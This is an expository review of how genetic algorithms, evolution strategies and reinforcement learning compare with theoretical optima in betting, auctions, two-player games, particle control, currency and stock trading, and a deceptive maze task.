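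Kendiukhov (2024), in *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems*, used a shared run in this way, though the agents evolved beliefs rather than bets. In each generation, 1,000 agents predicted the growth rate of a single run of 1,000 rounds with the 50% gain and 40% loss, and the ten with the closest predictions survived. Each agent calculated an expected value from its own estimate of the chance of winning. Over the generations, that estimate fell from the true 50% to about 39%, the value at which the expected growth matches the growth of a typical long run.

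Even when two bettors face the same rounds, the Kelly fraction is not the best choice against every rival. Tal and Tran show that, over a limited number of rounds, the strategy most likely to finish ahead of a given rival depends on what the rival does. Against a bettor who stakes 0.10 on the 60% coin for 100 shared rounds, staking 0.11 finishes ahead about 82% of the time, while staking 0.20, the Kelly fraction, does so only about 70% of the time. The Kelly bettor finishes ahead by more, but needs at least 58 winning rounds to do it, while the bettor staking 0.11 needs only 56. When both sides choose their strategies and start from random sizes, Tal and Tran prove that the only balanced outcome is for both to choose the Kelly strategy.

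### Why other simulations evolve caution

Some simulations of evolution give the opposite result. In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze, Olson and colleagues, 2013), each agent makes a single gamble in its lifetime. An agent with strategy χ receives 1/χ with probability χ and otherwise nothing, so the average payoff is always 1. An agent with χ = 0.9 gets about 1.1 nine times in ten, while one with χ = 0.1 gets 10 one time in ten. In a population of 100, the average χ after 950 generations was 0.69, clearly more cautious than the 0.5 expected by chance. In populations of 5,000 or more, there was little or no preference.

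Hintze and colleagues used fitness-proportional selection instead of truncation selection, so each agent's expected number of children was proportional to its payoff. Under this rule, doubling an agent's payoff less than doubles its expected number of children, because it also raises the total that the payoffs are divided by. Suppose a population has two members, and one always gets 10. If the other also always gets 10, it can expect half of the children. If it instead gets 5 or 15 with equal chance, its expected share is a third or 60%, which averages 47%. In a population of 100 where the other 99 always get 10, the same gamble reduces the expected number of children by only about 0.25%.

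A formula by the population geneticist John Gillespie predicts this preference for caution. It calculates effective fitness by subtracting the payoff's variance, divided by the population size, from the average payoff. In the simulations, the effect was about half as strong as predicted. It also faded when agents played the gamble many times, or when the payoff was small compared with their other income. Dividing a large population into groups of about 130 preserved the preference, even when agents often moved between groups.

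Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, compared the two selection rules in one simulation. Safe agents always got 10, and risky agents got 5 or 15 with equal chance. Under proportional selection, the safe strategy had a small advantage, taking over the population in 53% to 56% of runs that started from equal numbers. Under truncation selection, the result depended on how many agents survived. When only the top 10% survived, nearly all of them were risky agents, because about half of the risky agents had 15 and no safe agent had more than 10. When the top 75% survived, they included all the safe agents, and the safe strategy won.

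Truncation selection ignores how far a score is above or below the cut-off. When the cut-off is high, a wider spread of scores helps a policy because it raises the chance of passing, while very low scores carry no extra penalty. Proportional selection counts every payoff and slightly discounts the large ones. This is why luck favors riskier policies in a GA that keeps the top 2%, but made Hintze and colleagues' agents more cautious.

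The distribution of risky payoffs also matters. When the risky payoff was 25 one time in ten and 8.33 otherwise, keeping the top 20% favoured safe agents in nearly every run. Too few risky agents scored 25 to fill the surviving places, and safe agents, which scored 10, beat the rest.

Switching the betting GA to proportional selection would not make it find the Kelly fraction. In the gambles of Hintze and colleagues, all strategies have the same average payoff, so selection separates them only by penalizing variance. In the betting game, policies that bet more also have a higher average payoff. Wealth after 100 rounds is so unequal that a few lucky policies out of 100 would hold most of it and produce most of the children, much as they do under truncation selection.

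Proportional selection doesn't always lead to caution either. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, simulated agents that repeatedly choose between two gambles and sometimes pick the worse one by mistake. When 1,000 different strategies competed, those that overvalued large rewards usually won. The simulation calculated fitness from the expected value of the choices, so luck did not cause this result. Wu and Pulcu attribute it to the risk-seeking strategies making fewer mistakes, because they tracked the difference in value between the gambles more closely.

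A high cut-off is also dangerous in problems that don't involve money. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where someone permanently wrecks the robot on one trip in 100. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but over 23 or more trips the safe route has the higher expected total.

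A GA that kept the top 2% would need far longer runs to discover that the safe route is better. When nearly every robot takes the dangerous direct route, more than 2% of them outscore a robot on the safe route until each run lasts about 440 trips. In shorter runs, the survivors are robots that took the direct route and were lucky.

### Overfitting to one price history

Trading adds a difficulty because a market has only one price history, whereas a simulated coin can always be flipped again. Researchers usually score a trading policy by replaying that history, so every policy in every generation is tested on the same prices. This shared luck helps when comparing policies on that history, but it stays the same from one generation to the next.

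Suppose a policy guesses each day whether a price will rise or fall, and the test covers 2,500 trading days, or about ten years. A policy with no skill is right on 50% of days on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of 1,000 such policies will be right on about 53.2% of days, and the best of 100,000 on about 54.4%. Testing them again on the same prices gives the same figures, so repeated evaluation can't average out the luck.

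Real skill would have little effect on the results. If the policies' true success rates had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points around 50%, the top 2% would appear to be right on 52.5% of days, but their true success rate would be 50.1%.

With a fixed history, this gets worse over generations. A child that trades like its parent is lucky on the same days, and a mutation that happens to fit a few more days raises the score permanently. The GA can therefore build up luck over many generations, just as it builds up skill. With fresh draws, a child inherits its parent's weights but not its luck, and a lucky parent usually scores lower on the next test.

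Suppose a GA tests policies on the same 100 coin flips in every generation, and 66 of them are wins. A policy with one parameter, the fraction of its wealth to bet, will settle on 0.32. On new flips, its wealth will typically grow about 40% more slowly than with the Kelly fraction. The error is moderate because one parameter can hold little information about past flips. A network that also receives the round number as an input can learn to bet everything on the 66 winning rounds and nothing on the others, which multiplies its wealth by 2 to the power of 66. On new flips, it will almost certainly lose everything. A large network trained on prices can memorise in a similar way without round numbers, because it can recognise particular days from the pattern of recent prices.

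Scoring each generation on different stretches of the history makes this harder, as changing the seeds every 50 generations does, but only until the population has adapted to all the stretches. Researchers can also keep the most recent years out of training and test the final policy on them, but this test is reliable only once. If they evolve 20 policies without skill in separate runs and test each on the same 500 unused days, the best will be right on about 54% of those days, because picking the best run selects for luck.

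## How close do evolved agents come to a strategy known from theory?

A policy's score alone does not show how much better the policy could have been, but comparing it with the optimal strategy from theory does. Physicists and economists have worked out exact optimal strategies for some control problems, auctions and simple games. For investing and trading, the benchmark is usually weaker, such as the best strategy in a simplified model of the market, or the profit from leaving the money alone. Some studies evolve neural networks, while others evolve small programs, decision rules or a list of numbers.

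### Moving a particle with the least work

In *Benchmark control problems in nonequilibrium statistical mechanics* (2025), Whitelam, Casert and colleagues evolved neural networks to control simulated microscopic particles. In one task, a trap pulls on a particle like a spring, while heat makes the particle jitter at random. The centre of the trap has to move from position 0 to 5 in one unit of time, and the goal is to do as little work as possible, averaged over many runs.

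Physicists have derived the best way to move the trap. It should jump to 5/3 at the start, move steadily to 10/3, and jump to 5 at the end. In between the jumps, its position at time t is

λ(t) = 5(t + 1)/3

This takes 25/3, or about 8.333, units of work on average. Moving the trap at a constant speed all the way would take about 9.20, and jumping straight to 5 would take 12.5.

The network takes the time as input and outputs the trap's position, so it receives no information about the particle. The genetic algorithm (GA) worked much like the Deep GA, with 50 networks in each generation and the best ten as parents. Each network's fitness was its average work over 10,000 simulated runs, so luck had little influence on the ranking.

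In a final test of a million runs, the evolved network needed 8.337 units of work, with an uncertainty of about 0.004. This matches the theoretical optimum within the margin of error. Its path for the trap differed slightly from the optimal one, but this barely affected the work.

A gradient method also solved this task. Whitelam and colleagues backpropagated through the simulator to adjust eight points on the trap's path, with straight lines between them and jumps allowed at both ends. The method reached the optimum within a few minutes on a graphics processor, but its path had the right shape built in, which the network had to learn.

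The GA did less well when the particle had inertia. The best strategy then includes an infinitely sharp kick at the start, which sets the particle moving, and another at the end, which slows it down. The minimum work is 2.908 units, and the evolved network's strategy took 3.138, about 8% more. Whitelam and colleagues explain that a network like theirs produces smooth outputs and takes many training steps to learn sharp changes. The trap also controls the particle's speed only indirectly. The evolved network approximated the kicks with rapid but smooth swings of the trap.

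In some runs, the GA produced spikes too large for the simulator's time steps to resolve, and the calculated work fell well below the theoretical minimum. The researchers could tell that these results were false because the minimum was known, but on a task with no known answer, they might have looked like a breakthrough. Whitelam and colleagues advise repeating such a test with smaller time steps to see whether the result changes.

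### Bidding in auctions

The auction studies use evolution strategies (ES) rather than a GA. Li and Wellman train a bidding network to minimise its regret, which is the most a bidder could gain by switching strategies while everyone else keeps theirs. Regret is zero at an equilibrium.

Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each have a value between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. If both bid their full value, neither makes a profit. If only one of them switched to bidding half their value, that bidder would earn 1/12 on average, so each bidder's regret is about 0.083.

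The method runs one ES inside another. The outer ES changes the bidding network to lower its regret. The inner ES measures each candidate's regret by training an opponent against it and recording how much more the opponent earns than the candidate earns against copies of itself.

Li and Wellman tested seven auctions with known equilibria. Three were first-price auctions, with two, three and four bidders. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the equilibrium bid on an item worth 100 is 100. In a third-price auction, the winner pays only the third-highest bid, so the equilibrium bid is above the item's value: 200 with three bidders and 150 with four. In all seven, the plots of the learned bids follow the equilibria.

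An auction can have other equilibria. Bichler and colleagues point out that in a second-price auction, one bidder can bid the highest possible value while the others bid zero, and nobody gains by switching. Li and Wellman's method could not find this equilibrium because all its bidders use the same strategy. They suggest that the equilibria it found may be the only ones a neural network can represent.

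The method failed to reproduce the known equilibrium of the all-pay auction, where every bidder pays their bid, win or lose. With two bidders and values between 0 and 1, we can derive this equilibrium in a few steps. Let b(v) be the equilibrium bid of someone with value v. A bidder who bids as if their value were z wins with probability z and always pays b(z), so the expected profit is

vz − b(z)

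The honest choice z = v is best only if the slope of b at v equals v, which gives b(v) = v²/2. The equilibrium bid therefore follows a curve that stays close to zero for low values, while the equilibria that the method did find are all straight lines. Li and Wellman describe the solutions of such games as more complex.

Bichler and colleagues instead let the bidders learn from one another. All bidders update their networks at the same time, each following an ES estimate of the slope of its own profit. In many games, learning like this never settles, because each player keeps reacting to the others. But when all bidders are alike and use the same strategy, the auction becomes a potential game, in which a single quantity rises whenever any bidder improves. Learning then converges to a local equilibrium, where no bidder can gain from a small change in strategy. A large change might still raise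 a bidder's profit, so Bichler and colleagues compared the learned strategies with known equilibria and found that they matched wherever an equilibrium was available.

They then used the method on auctions with no known solution. In one, two bidders each want a single item and a third wants both. Theory predicts that some auction rules for this case allocate the items inefficiently if the bidders are indifferent to risk. Results from the trained networks suggest that the inefficiency is smaller when bidders dislike risk.

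### Evolving a rule for games between two players

In *Cold play*, Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé (2020) evolved computer programs rather than networks. Each of 2,000 agents had two programs of at most 32 machine instructions. The agents played random two-player games in which both players chose one of two to ten actions at the same time. In each of 100,000 rounds, the algorithm held 50 contests among four randomly chosen agents each. In each contest, it replaced the two lowest earners' programs with copies of the two winners' programs, often with crossover and mutation. It also replaced 10 of the 1,000 games every round, so memorising games was of little use.

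The evolved agents are compared with the Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In random games with exactly one such pair, the evolved players chose it 83.8% of the time. This share ranged only from 83.0% to 84.6% across 100 runs, so the searches were not stopping at random points.

Nearly all the agents evolved the same kind of rule. For each possible outcome of a game, the rule adds up what the agent would lose by switching to each of its other actions, does the same for the opponent, and multiplies the two sums if both are positive. The agent then plays its action from the outcome with the largest product. That outcome may not be a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching alone, because large losses from some switches can outweigh a small gain from another.

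The traveller's dilemma shows how this leads away from the Nash equilibrium. Two travellers each claim a whole number of dollars from 4 to 11 for lost luggage, and the airline pays both the lower claim. It also takes a penalty R from the higher claimant and gives it to the lower one. With R = 2, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 4, because a traveller gains by claiming one dollar less than the other whenever the other claims more than 4.

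If both agents claim 4, switching to any of the seven other claims lowers an agent's payoff by R, so the evolved rule's sum is 7R. If both claim 11, switching to a lower claim k gives a payoff of k + R, a loss of 11 − k − R. These losses add up to 28 − 7R over the seven lower claims. The two sums are equal when R = 2, and at that penalty half of the agents claimed 4 and half claimed 11. With a smaller penalty they all claimed 11, and with a larger one they all claimed 4. People in experiments also make high claims when the penalty is small.

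The evolved agents departed from theory in other well-known games. When one agent had to offer another a share of five dollars, which the other could refuse, it offered two. Any division can be a Nash equilibrium, but the standard refinement, which rules out empty threats to refuse, predicts an offer of zero. In experiments, people offer about 40% on average.

In other games the agents matched the theory. They always confessed in the prisoner's dilemma and played rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. In a game where two people want to meet but prefer different events, 59% chose their own favourite, against 60% in the equilibrium that mixes both actions. Different agents made different choices, so no single agent needed to randomise in these proportions.

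The programs could have expressed the Nash rule exactly by taking the smallest loss instead of the sum, so the evolved rule must have had an advantage. The table shows each agent type's average payoff against each opponent type in games with one Nash equilibrium.

| | Against evolved agents | Against Nash players |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved agent | 9.09 | 7.51 |
| Nash player | 7.76 | 8.69 |

Each type earns more than a lone newcomer of the other type. A Nash player who joins a population of evolved agents earns 1.33 less than they do, and an evolved agent who joins a population of Nash players earns 1.18 less. Evolved agents playing one another also earn more than Nash players playing one another. In a revised version of the paper, Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé give these higher payoffs as a reason why Nash players cannot take over.

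The algorithm also kept adding random programs to the population, so an agent sometimes met an opponent that played badly. A rule that takes account of every possible switch is safer against such opponents than one that assumes perfect play. The evolved rule was still not the best reply to its own population, since a player who knew how everyone else would act could have earned 8% more. That gain would become a 7.8% loss if the opponents then adjusted.

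### A GA that invests in a periodic market

Evolved agents can also match a benchmark that is questionable. *Risk-Seeking versus Risk-Avoiding Investments in Noisy Periodic Environments* (Navarro, Walter and Schweitzer, 2008) simulates a market whose returns rise and fall in a 100-step cycle, with added noise. At each step, an agent invests between 10% and 100% of its budget. A return of −1 loses the whole investment, and a return of 1 doubles it.

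The GA evolved a population of 1,000 lists of investment fractions rather than a neural network. Each list had 100 fractions, one for each step of the cycle. A list's fitness was the sum, over one cycle, of each fraction multiplied by the return at that step. The top 30% of lists survived unchanged, and crossover and mutation produced the rest.

Navarro and colleagues compare the GA's strategy with what they call the optimal strategy, which invests everything during the half of the cycle when returns are positive on average and the minimum during the other half. The GA found a strategy close to this on its own. The match improved over the simulation's 1,000 cycles and was better when there was less noise.

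The GA also ended with more money than most of the other methods, such as predicting the next return from a moving average, though slightly less when noise was low. But it had an advantage, because Navarro and colleagues made its list exactly as long as the market's cycle, while the other methods were given only past returns.

All-or-nothing investing follows from the fitness function. Each step's contribution to the sum is proportional to the fraction invested, so a larger fraction scores higher whenever the average return at that step is positive. The fitness function leaves out compounding, under which large bets on uncertain returns can reduce long-run growth.

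Suppose noise makes up 90% of the return. At the best moment of the cycle, the return is equally likely to be anywhere between −80% and +100%, with an average of +10%. Investing everything shrinks wealth by about 5% in a typical step. Wealth grows fastest, by about 1.9% per step, when about 37% of it is invested. A GA with this fitness would still favor agents that invest everything.

Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that investing in proportion to the expected return is better when noise is high, but they conclude that investing the whole budget is the best rule. They measured success by the average budget over 100 trials, which a few lucky trials can dominate. The genetic algorithm found the best strategy for its own fitness function, which is different from the strategy that makes wealth grow fastest.

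### Gradient-trained agents make the same mistake

Agents trained by gradient descent can also miss the growth-optimal bet. In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) trained neural networks by gradient descent on two gambles that multiply the player's wealth.

In one gamble, a safe option multiplies wealth by 1.2, while a risky option halves it with probability p and doubles it otherwise. An agent should take the risk when p is below 0.53 if it maximises expected wealth, but only when p is below 0.37 if it maximises long-run growth. At p = 0.45, the risky option multiplies wealth by 1.325 on average, but over many rounds it typically grows wealth by only 7% per round, compared with 20% for the safe option.

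Verbruggen and colleagues trained DQN agents at many values of p. When each training episode contained a single decision, the agents switched to the safe option at a p of about 0.53. When an episode contained several decisions in a row, the switching point moved towards 0.37. The agents were still rewarded for changes in wealth, not in the logarithm of wealth.

In the other gamble, the agent chose what fraction of its wealth to invest. The invested part tripled with probability p and otherwise fell to a fifth. The Kelly fraction here is

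f = (2.8p − 0.8)/1.6

which is 0.375 at p = 0.5. Maximising expected wealth instead means investing everything as soon as p is above 0.29. For this task, Verbruggen and colleagues used an actor-critic method, a policy gradient with a second network that estimates returns. After training on single rounds, the agents invested close to all or nothing. When one chosen fraction applied for up to 20 rounds before the reward, they came close to the Kelly fraction.

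At p = 0.5, investing everything typically shrinks wealth by 23% per round, while investing the Kelly fraction grows it by 11%.

The fraction that maximizes expected wealth is the same for repeated bets as for a single bet. Over 20 rounds at p = 0.5, investing everything multiplies wealth by about 12,000 on average, more than any smaller fraction does. But 64% of that average comes from runs with at least 19 wins, which happen about once in 50,000 episodes. Each agent trained for 100,000 episodes, so it would get about two such runs even if it always invested everything.

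Verbruggen and colleagues give a similar explanation, that typical outcomes dominate the agent's experience. If so, the agents found the Kelly fraction because they had too few extreme wins in training to learn the expected-wealth strategy. Training on more episodes with the same number of rounds could then raise their bets, as averaging wealth over more runs does in a GA.

A single network that had to learn the right fraction for every value of p needed more episodes and longer games, and was harder to train stably. Long games may not be enough for every method. In a similar game studied by Baumann and colleagues, PPO learned to bet well only when its reward was the change in log wealth.

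### Currency trading against an exact solution

Nobody knows the best strategy in real markets, but researchers can solve a simplified model of a market exactly. Dempster, Payne and colleagues (2001) did this for the pound-dollar exchange rate in *Computational Learning Techniques for Intraday FX Trading Using Popular Technical Indicators*. Every 15 minutes, a program decided which of the two currencies to hold, using 16 yes-or-no signals from eight common trading indicators, such as whether a recent average price had crossed a longer-term one.

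Sixteen signals allow 65,536 combinations, but only a few hundred occurred in a year. To build the model, Dempster and colleagues counted how often each combination followed another and estimated the average price change that came next. They then used linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the best strategy for this model in about four seconds.

The researchers compared this strategy with Q-learning and with rules evolved by a GA. Each evolved rule was a tree that combined up to 16 signals with AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). The GA ran with a population of 250 for 100 generations, which took about eight minutes, the same as Q-learning. Every method trained on one year of prices and traded in the following month, and they repeated this for 48 months, using data from 1994 onwards.

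On the training data, the evolved rules did worse than the other methods. In the following months, all methods made similar profits when trading was free. With costs of up to 0.08% per trade, the evolved rules did best, although no method made a significant profit at realistic costs. The evolved rules beat a strategy that was exactly optimal for the model because the model only approximated the market.

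Dempster and colleagues attribute this to the limit on tree size. A small tree has to treat similar combinations of signals alike. The exact solution and Q-learning both learned a separate action for every combination, so they could fit the noise in each one. When a new combination appeared, they kept the currency they already held.

The comparison slightly favored the evolved rules and Q-learning because, unlike the exact solution, they could take into account which currency they held, which matters when every switch has a cost.

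Another GA in the same study overfitted badly. It tuned a simpler method that estimated the expected price rise after each combination of signals and traded when the estimate crossed a threshold. This method had only three settings to tune, but its estimates came from the training data. When trading had a cost, it earned the most on that data, but it lost heavily afterwards at realistic costs. The other GA's rule trees avoided this because of what they could represent.

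### Buying and holding, or not trading at all

According to the theory of efficient markets, prices already reflect the available information, so no trading rule based on past prices should consistently beat buying and holding an index fund after costs.

*Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules* (Allen and Karjalainen, 1999) tested the prediction on daily prices of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1928 to 1995. Allen and Karjalainen evolved decision trees that combined past prices, moving averages and recent highs and lows. Each tree was a trading rule that signalled each day whether to hold the index or Treasury bills, which pay a nearly risk-free return.

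The fitness of a rule was its return above buy-and-hold over five years. After each generation, the algorithm tested the fittest rule on the next two years and saved it if it beat the previous best over that period. The last saved rule then traded in all the remaining years up to 1995. Allen and Karjalainen ran 100 searches from ten starting years, and 89 produced a rule.

The table shows how the rules did in the years after training, at three levels of trading cost.

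| Cost of each purchase or sale | Trades per year | Average return compared with buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | −1.0 percentage points a year |
| 0.25% | 3.8 | −2.1 |
| 0.5% | 1.4 | −2.4 |

At the middle cost, the rules on average did worse than buy-and-hold in nine of the ten test periods. They held the index on only 57% of days, so on the other days they gave up the extra return that stocks usually earn over Treasury bills. They would have needed good timing to make up for this.

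The rules did have some skill at timing. In seven of the ten test periods, the index returned more than its overall average on the days the rules held it, and for 36 of the 89 rules the difference in returns between days in and out of the market was statistically significant. The rules' annual returns also varied less, with a standard deviation of 10.0% against 14.7% for the index, so a cautious investor might still prefer them. Allen and Karjalainen attribute the timing largely to the known tendency of the index's return on one day to resemble its return on the next.

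Pedersen and Crandall argue in *Can a Machine Learning Model Consistently Learn Profitable Trading Strategies* that a learning algorithm that trades currencies should at least match the strategy of never trading, which makes a profit of exactly zero.

One study tested 26 algorithms on three currency pairs, using ten years of prices and realistic fees. A GA tuned every algorithm's settings to maximise net profit. Fourteen of the algorithms were ordinary trading rules, and the rest included price-forecasting neural networks and methods that choose which rule to follow at each moment. The GA did not evolve the networks' weights. In the longer of two experiments, each algorithm trained on one year and traded in the next, starting with 10,000 dollars.

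Only one algorithm made an average profit, of 11 dollars a year with a standard error of 106. It was one of the methods that switch between the tuned rules. The 26 algorithms together lost an average of 618 dollars a year. The more an algorithm traded, the more it lost, with a correlation of −0.97 between number of trades and profit. Programs that traded at random did about as well as learning algorithms that traded equally often, so the losses came mainly from fees.

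A single test could easily have been misleading. In a shorter experiment, one GA-tuned rule made more than 4,000 dollars in a year of trading dollars against yen, but in the longer experiment it lost an average of 803 dollars a year. Another rule, for trading euros and dollars, also looked promising at first but was the worst of all 26, with an average loss of 1,374 dollars.

### Hits, near misses and misses

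Of these studies, only the one by Whitelam and colleagues used a GA to evolve neural network weights, and its networks received only the time as input. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether a GA can find a theoretically optimal policy that responds to observations. The table includes the gradient-trained agents for comparison.

| Result | Study and benchmark | What the method trained | Finding |
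|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Whitelam and colleagues, least work, no inertia | Network, by GA | 8.337 units of work; the minimum is 8.333 |
| Hit | Li and Wellman, equilibria of first-, second- and third-price auctions | Network, by ES | Learned bids follow the known equilibria |
| Hit | Bichler and colleagues, auctions with known equilibria | Network, by ES | Learned bids match them |
| Hit, but not the best for growth | Navarro and colleagues, all-or-nothing investing | List of 100 fractions, by GA | Close match, better at low noise |
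| Near miss | Whitelam and colleagues, least work with inertia | Network, by GA | 8% more work than the minimum |
| Near miss | Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé, Nash equilibrium | Small programs, by genetic programming | Both players choose it in 83.8% of cases |
| Mixed | Dempster and colleagues, exact solution of a market model | Decision trees, by GA | Better than the benchmark after costs, but no profit at realistic costs |
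| Miss | Li and Wellman, equilibrium of the all-pay auction | Network, by ES | Not reproduced |
| Miss | Allen and Karjalainen, buy-and-hold | Decision trees, by GA | 2.1 percentage points a year worse at a cost of 0.25% |
| Miss | Pedersen and Crandall, zero profit | Settings of 26 algorithms, by GA | One broke even and 25 lost money |
| Depends on training | Verbruggen and colleagues, Kelly fraction | Network, by policy gradient | All or nothing after single rounds, close to Kelly after repeated rounds |

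## Why can a working search still miss the strategy theory favours?

A search can work as intended, with fitness rising for the whole run, and still end some distance from the theoretical benchmark. One reason is luck, which led the betting GA to twice the Kelly fraction. Five other reasons need different remedies: the benchmark may be the answer to a different problem, many strategies may earn almost the same, the reward may lead the search to a local optimum, mutation may wipe out the best strategy, or the opponents may keep changing.

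### A benchmark for a different problem

In 2016, Haghani and Dewey gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a coin that the players knew came up heads 60% of the time. The players had 30 minutes, enough for about 300 bets, and could take home at most $250. On average they took home $91, and 28% of them lost everything.

The Kelly fraction for this coin is 20%. It maximises long-run growth when there is always another round and wealth can grow without limit, but this game has a last round and a cap. With 25 dollars and one bet left, a player who bets 20% finishes with 26 dollars on average, while one who bets everything averages 30. A player with 240 dollars and one bet left should bet 10 dollars, the most the 250-dollar cap allows them to win. The Kelly bet of 48 dollars risks more for the same gain and lowers the expected payout to 226.80 dollars.

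*The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, a web page with several exact solutions, finds the best strategy by working backwards from the last bet. Let Vₙ(w) be the expected payout of a player who has w dollars and n bets left and plays as well as possible. With no bets left, this is just w, and at the cap it is always 250. Otherwise

Vₙ(w) = maxₓ [0.6 Vₙ₋₁(w + x) + 0.4 Vₙ₋₁(w − x)]

where x is the size of the bet, and any total above 250 dollars counts as 250. Each value depends only on values with one bet fewer, so a computer can fill them in one round at a time. For 25 dollars and 300 bets, the result is 246.61 dollars. In simulations, a player who always bet 20% until reaching the cap averaged about 236. The difference was larger in shorter games: with 23 bets, the best strategy is worth about 94 dollars, and the 20% bettor averaged 59.

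The best opening bet also depends on the length of the game. It is the whole 25 dollars in a game of up to three bets, 10 dollars in a game of four, and about 3 dollars, or 12%, in a game of 150.

A GA that evolved a network for this game, with average payout as its fitness, should therefore move away from the Kelly fraction. Judged against the 20% rule, the evolved network would have missed the right strategy, although it earned more. Gradient methods have the same problem, since any method that raises the average payout will move away from the Kelly fraction. Similarly, the Nash equilibrium was an uncertain benchmark for Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé's evolved players because some of their opponents played badly.

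### When many strategies earn almost the same

In Haghani and Dewey's simulations of the capped game, players who always bet 10%, 15% or 20% of their money reached the cap about 95% of the time, compared with about 70% for those who bet 5% or 40%. Scores therefore differ little between 10% and 20%, which makes the best fraction hard to identify. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* gives 12% as the best constant fraction, based on 5,000 simulated games for each whole percentage. An average over 5,000 games is uncertain by up to about $0.80, which is probably more than the true difference in average winnings between betting 11% and 13%.

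Payoffs are often flat near the best strategy. At the top of a smooth payoff curve the slope is zero, so the loss from a small error grows with the square of the error. In the first-price auction against a rival who bids half of a random value, the expected profit is 2b(v − b), and the best bid is v/2. If the bid is too high or too low by a fraction e, so that b = (1 + e)v/2, the profit becomes

(v²/2)(1 − e²)

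A 10% error in the bid reduces the average profit by 1%. For example, if an item is worth 0.8, a bid of 0.40 earns 0.3200 on average and a bid of 0.36 earns 0.3168.

A single auction pays either nothing or about 0.4, so luck easily hides a difference of 0.0032 in average payoff. To make the difference twice as large as its standard error, a GA would need to test each bid in about 25,000 auctions, or about 5,400 if both bids face the same rivals. To distinguish a bid of 0.400 from one 1% lower, at 0.396, it would need about 200 million auctions for each bid, or 5 million if both face the same rivals. With fewer auctions, luck mostly determines how these bids rank, and the population drifts around the best bid without settling on it.

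Gradient methods have the same difficulty, but less severely. As a bid approaches the best one, the slope shrinks in proportion to the error, while the lost profit shrinks with the square of the error. At a bid of 0.36, the slope is still 0.16, so the profits from a mirrored pair of bids at 0.31 and 0.41 differ by 0.016. That is five times the difference in profit between 0.36 and the best bid. A gradient method can therefore get closer to the best bid with the same number of auctions, though eventually the slope also becomes too small to measure.

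A comparison with theory should therefore report the payoff lost as well as the distance from the benchmark strategy. The path that Whitelam and colleagues evolved for their particle trap looked different from the optimal one but needed hardly any more work. Such a miss doesn't matter if the goal is to earn the payoff, but an evolved policy may be a poor guide if the goal is to discover what the best strategy looks like.

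### Rewards that lead into a dead end

Deception is a different problem, because the search ends far from the best score. Such and colleagues studied it with the Image Hard Maze, in which a small wheeled robot has to reach a goal. The network receives an 84-by-84-pixel image of the maze from above and sets the robot's speed and rotation. The closer the robot ends to the goal, measured in a straight line through the walls, the higher its reward. Some dead ends are close to the goal by this measure, and a robot inside one has to move away from the goal to get out, which lowers its score.

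The GA, rewarded only for getting closer, got stuck in one of these traps, and DQN ended up in the same one. A2C, a policy gradient method similar to A3C, often visited that trap early in training but eventually got stuck elsewhere in the maze, for reasons Such and colleagues could not explain. DQN and A2C received a reward at every step for reducing their distance to the goal, which gives more information but is misleading in the same way. Deception therefore affects gradient methods too. Testing each policy more often doesn't help either, because a more accurate score only leads the search into the trap more reliably.

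Novelty search ignores the reward and selects the networks whose behaviour differs most from what earlier networks did. It requires a short description of behaviour, which here was the robot's position at the end of its 400 steps. Each generation had 20,000 new networks and went as follows:

1. The algorithm mutates randomly chosen parents, as in the Deep GA, and runs each child through the maze once. One run is enough because the maze involves no chance.
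2. It records where each robot ended.
3. For each robot, it finds the 25 nearest end positions among the current population and an archive of earlier ones. The average squared distance to these positions is the robot's novelty.
4. It adds each new end position to the archive with a probability of 1%, or about 200 positions per generation.
5. It ranks the networks by novelty instead of reward, and the top 61 become parents.

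Suppose the algorithm used three neighbours instead of 25. A robot that ends at (5, 5), with neighbours at (5, 6), (6, 5) and (4, 4), has squared distances of 1, 1 and 2, which average to a novelty of about 1.3. Another ends at (9, 2), with neighbours at (9, 5), (6, 2) and (7, 0), and has a novelty of about 8.7. The second robot ranks higher even if the first ended closer to the goal. As more robots end in the same dead end, its novelty falls and selection favours robots that end elsewhere. The archive keeps a place from counting as new again after the population has left it.

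When the GA selected for novelty instead of reward, it explored the whole maze and found the goal, with a network of more than four million weights. It used the reward only to identify the best robot in each generation.

Novelty search depends on a good description of behaviour. A search for new end positions eventually reaches the goal, but a robot's end position doesn't capture how efficiently it walked. Conti and colleagues added novelty to evolution strategies (ES) and tested it on the humanoid. On the ordinary task, which isn't deceptive, novelty alone taught the humanoid to walk but scored lower than ES with the normal reward. When an enclosure blocked the way, novelty alone avoided getting stuck, but progress was slow.

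The best version combined reward and novelty, starting with all the weight on reward. It shifted weight towards novelty when the reward stopped improving, and back towards reward once the reward rose again. In the task with the enclosure, the humanoid first walked into the trap, then got out as the weight on novelty grew, and ended with the highest reward of all the versions. On the ordinary task, this version did about as well as ES.

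### Good strategies that mutation destroys

ES also failed in the Image Hard Maze. In eight of ten runs, the cause was a narrow corridor rather than deception. ES could not reliably get the robot through it, so the robot got stuck near an earlier dead end. Such and colleagues attribute this to the averaging in ES. If many noisy copies hit the corridor's walls, the average score falls as the central network moves further in, even though the best copies get closer to the goal. In the other two runs, ES passed the corridor and ended in the same trap as the GA.

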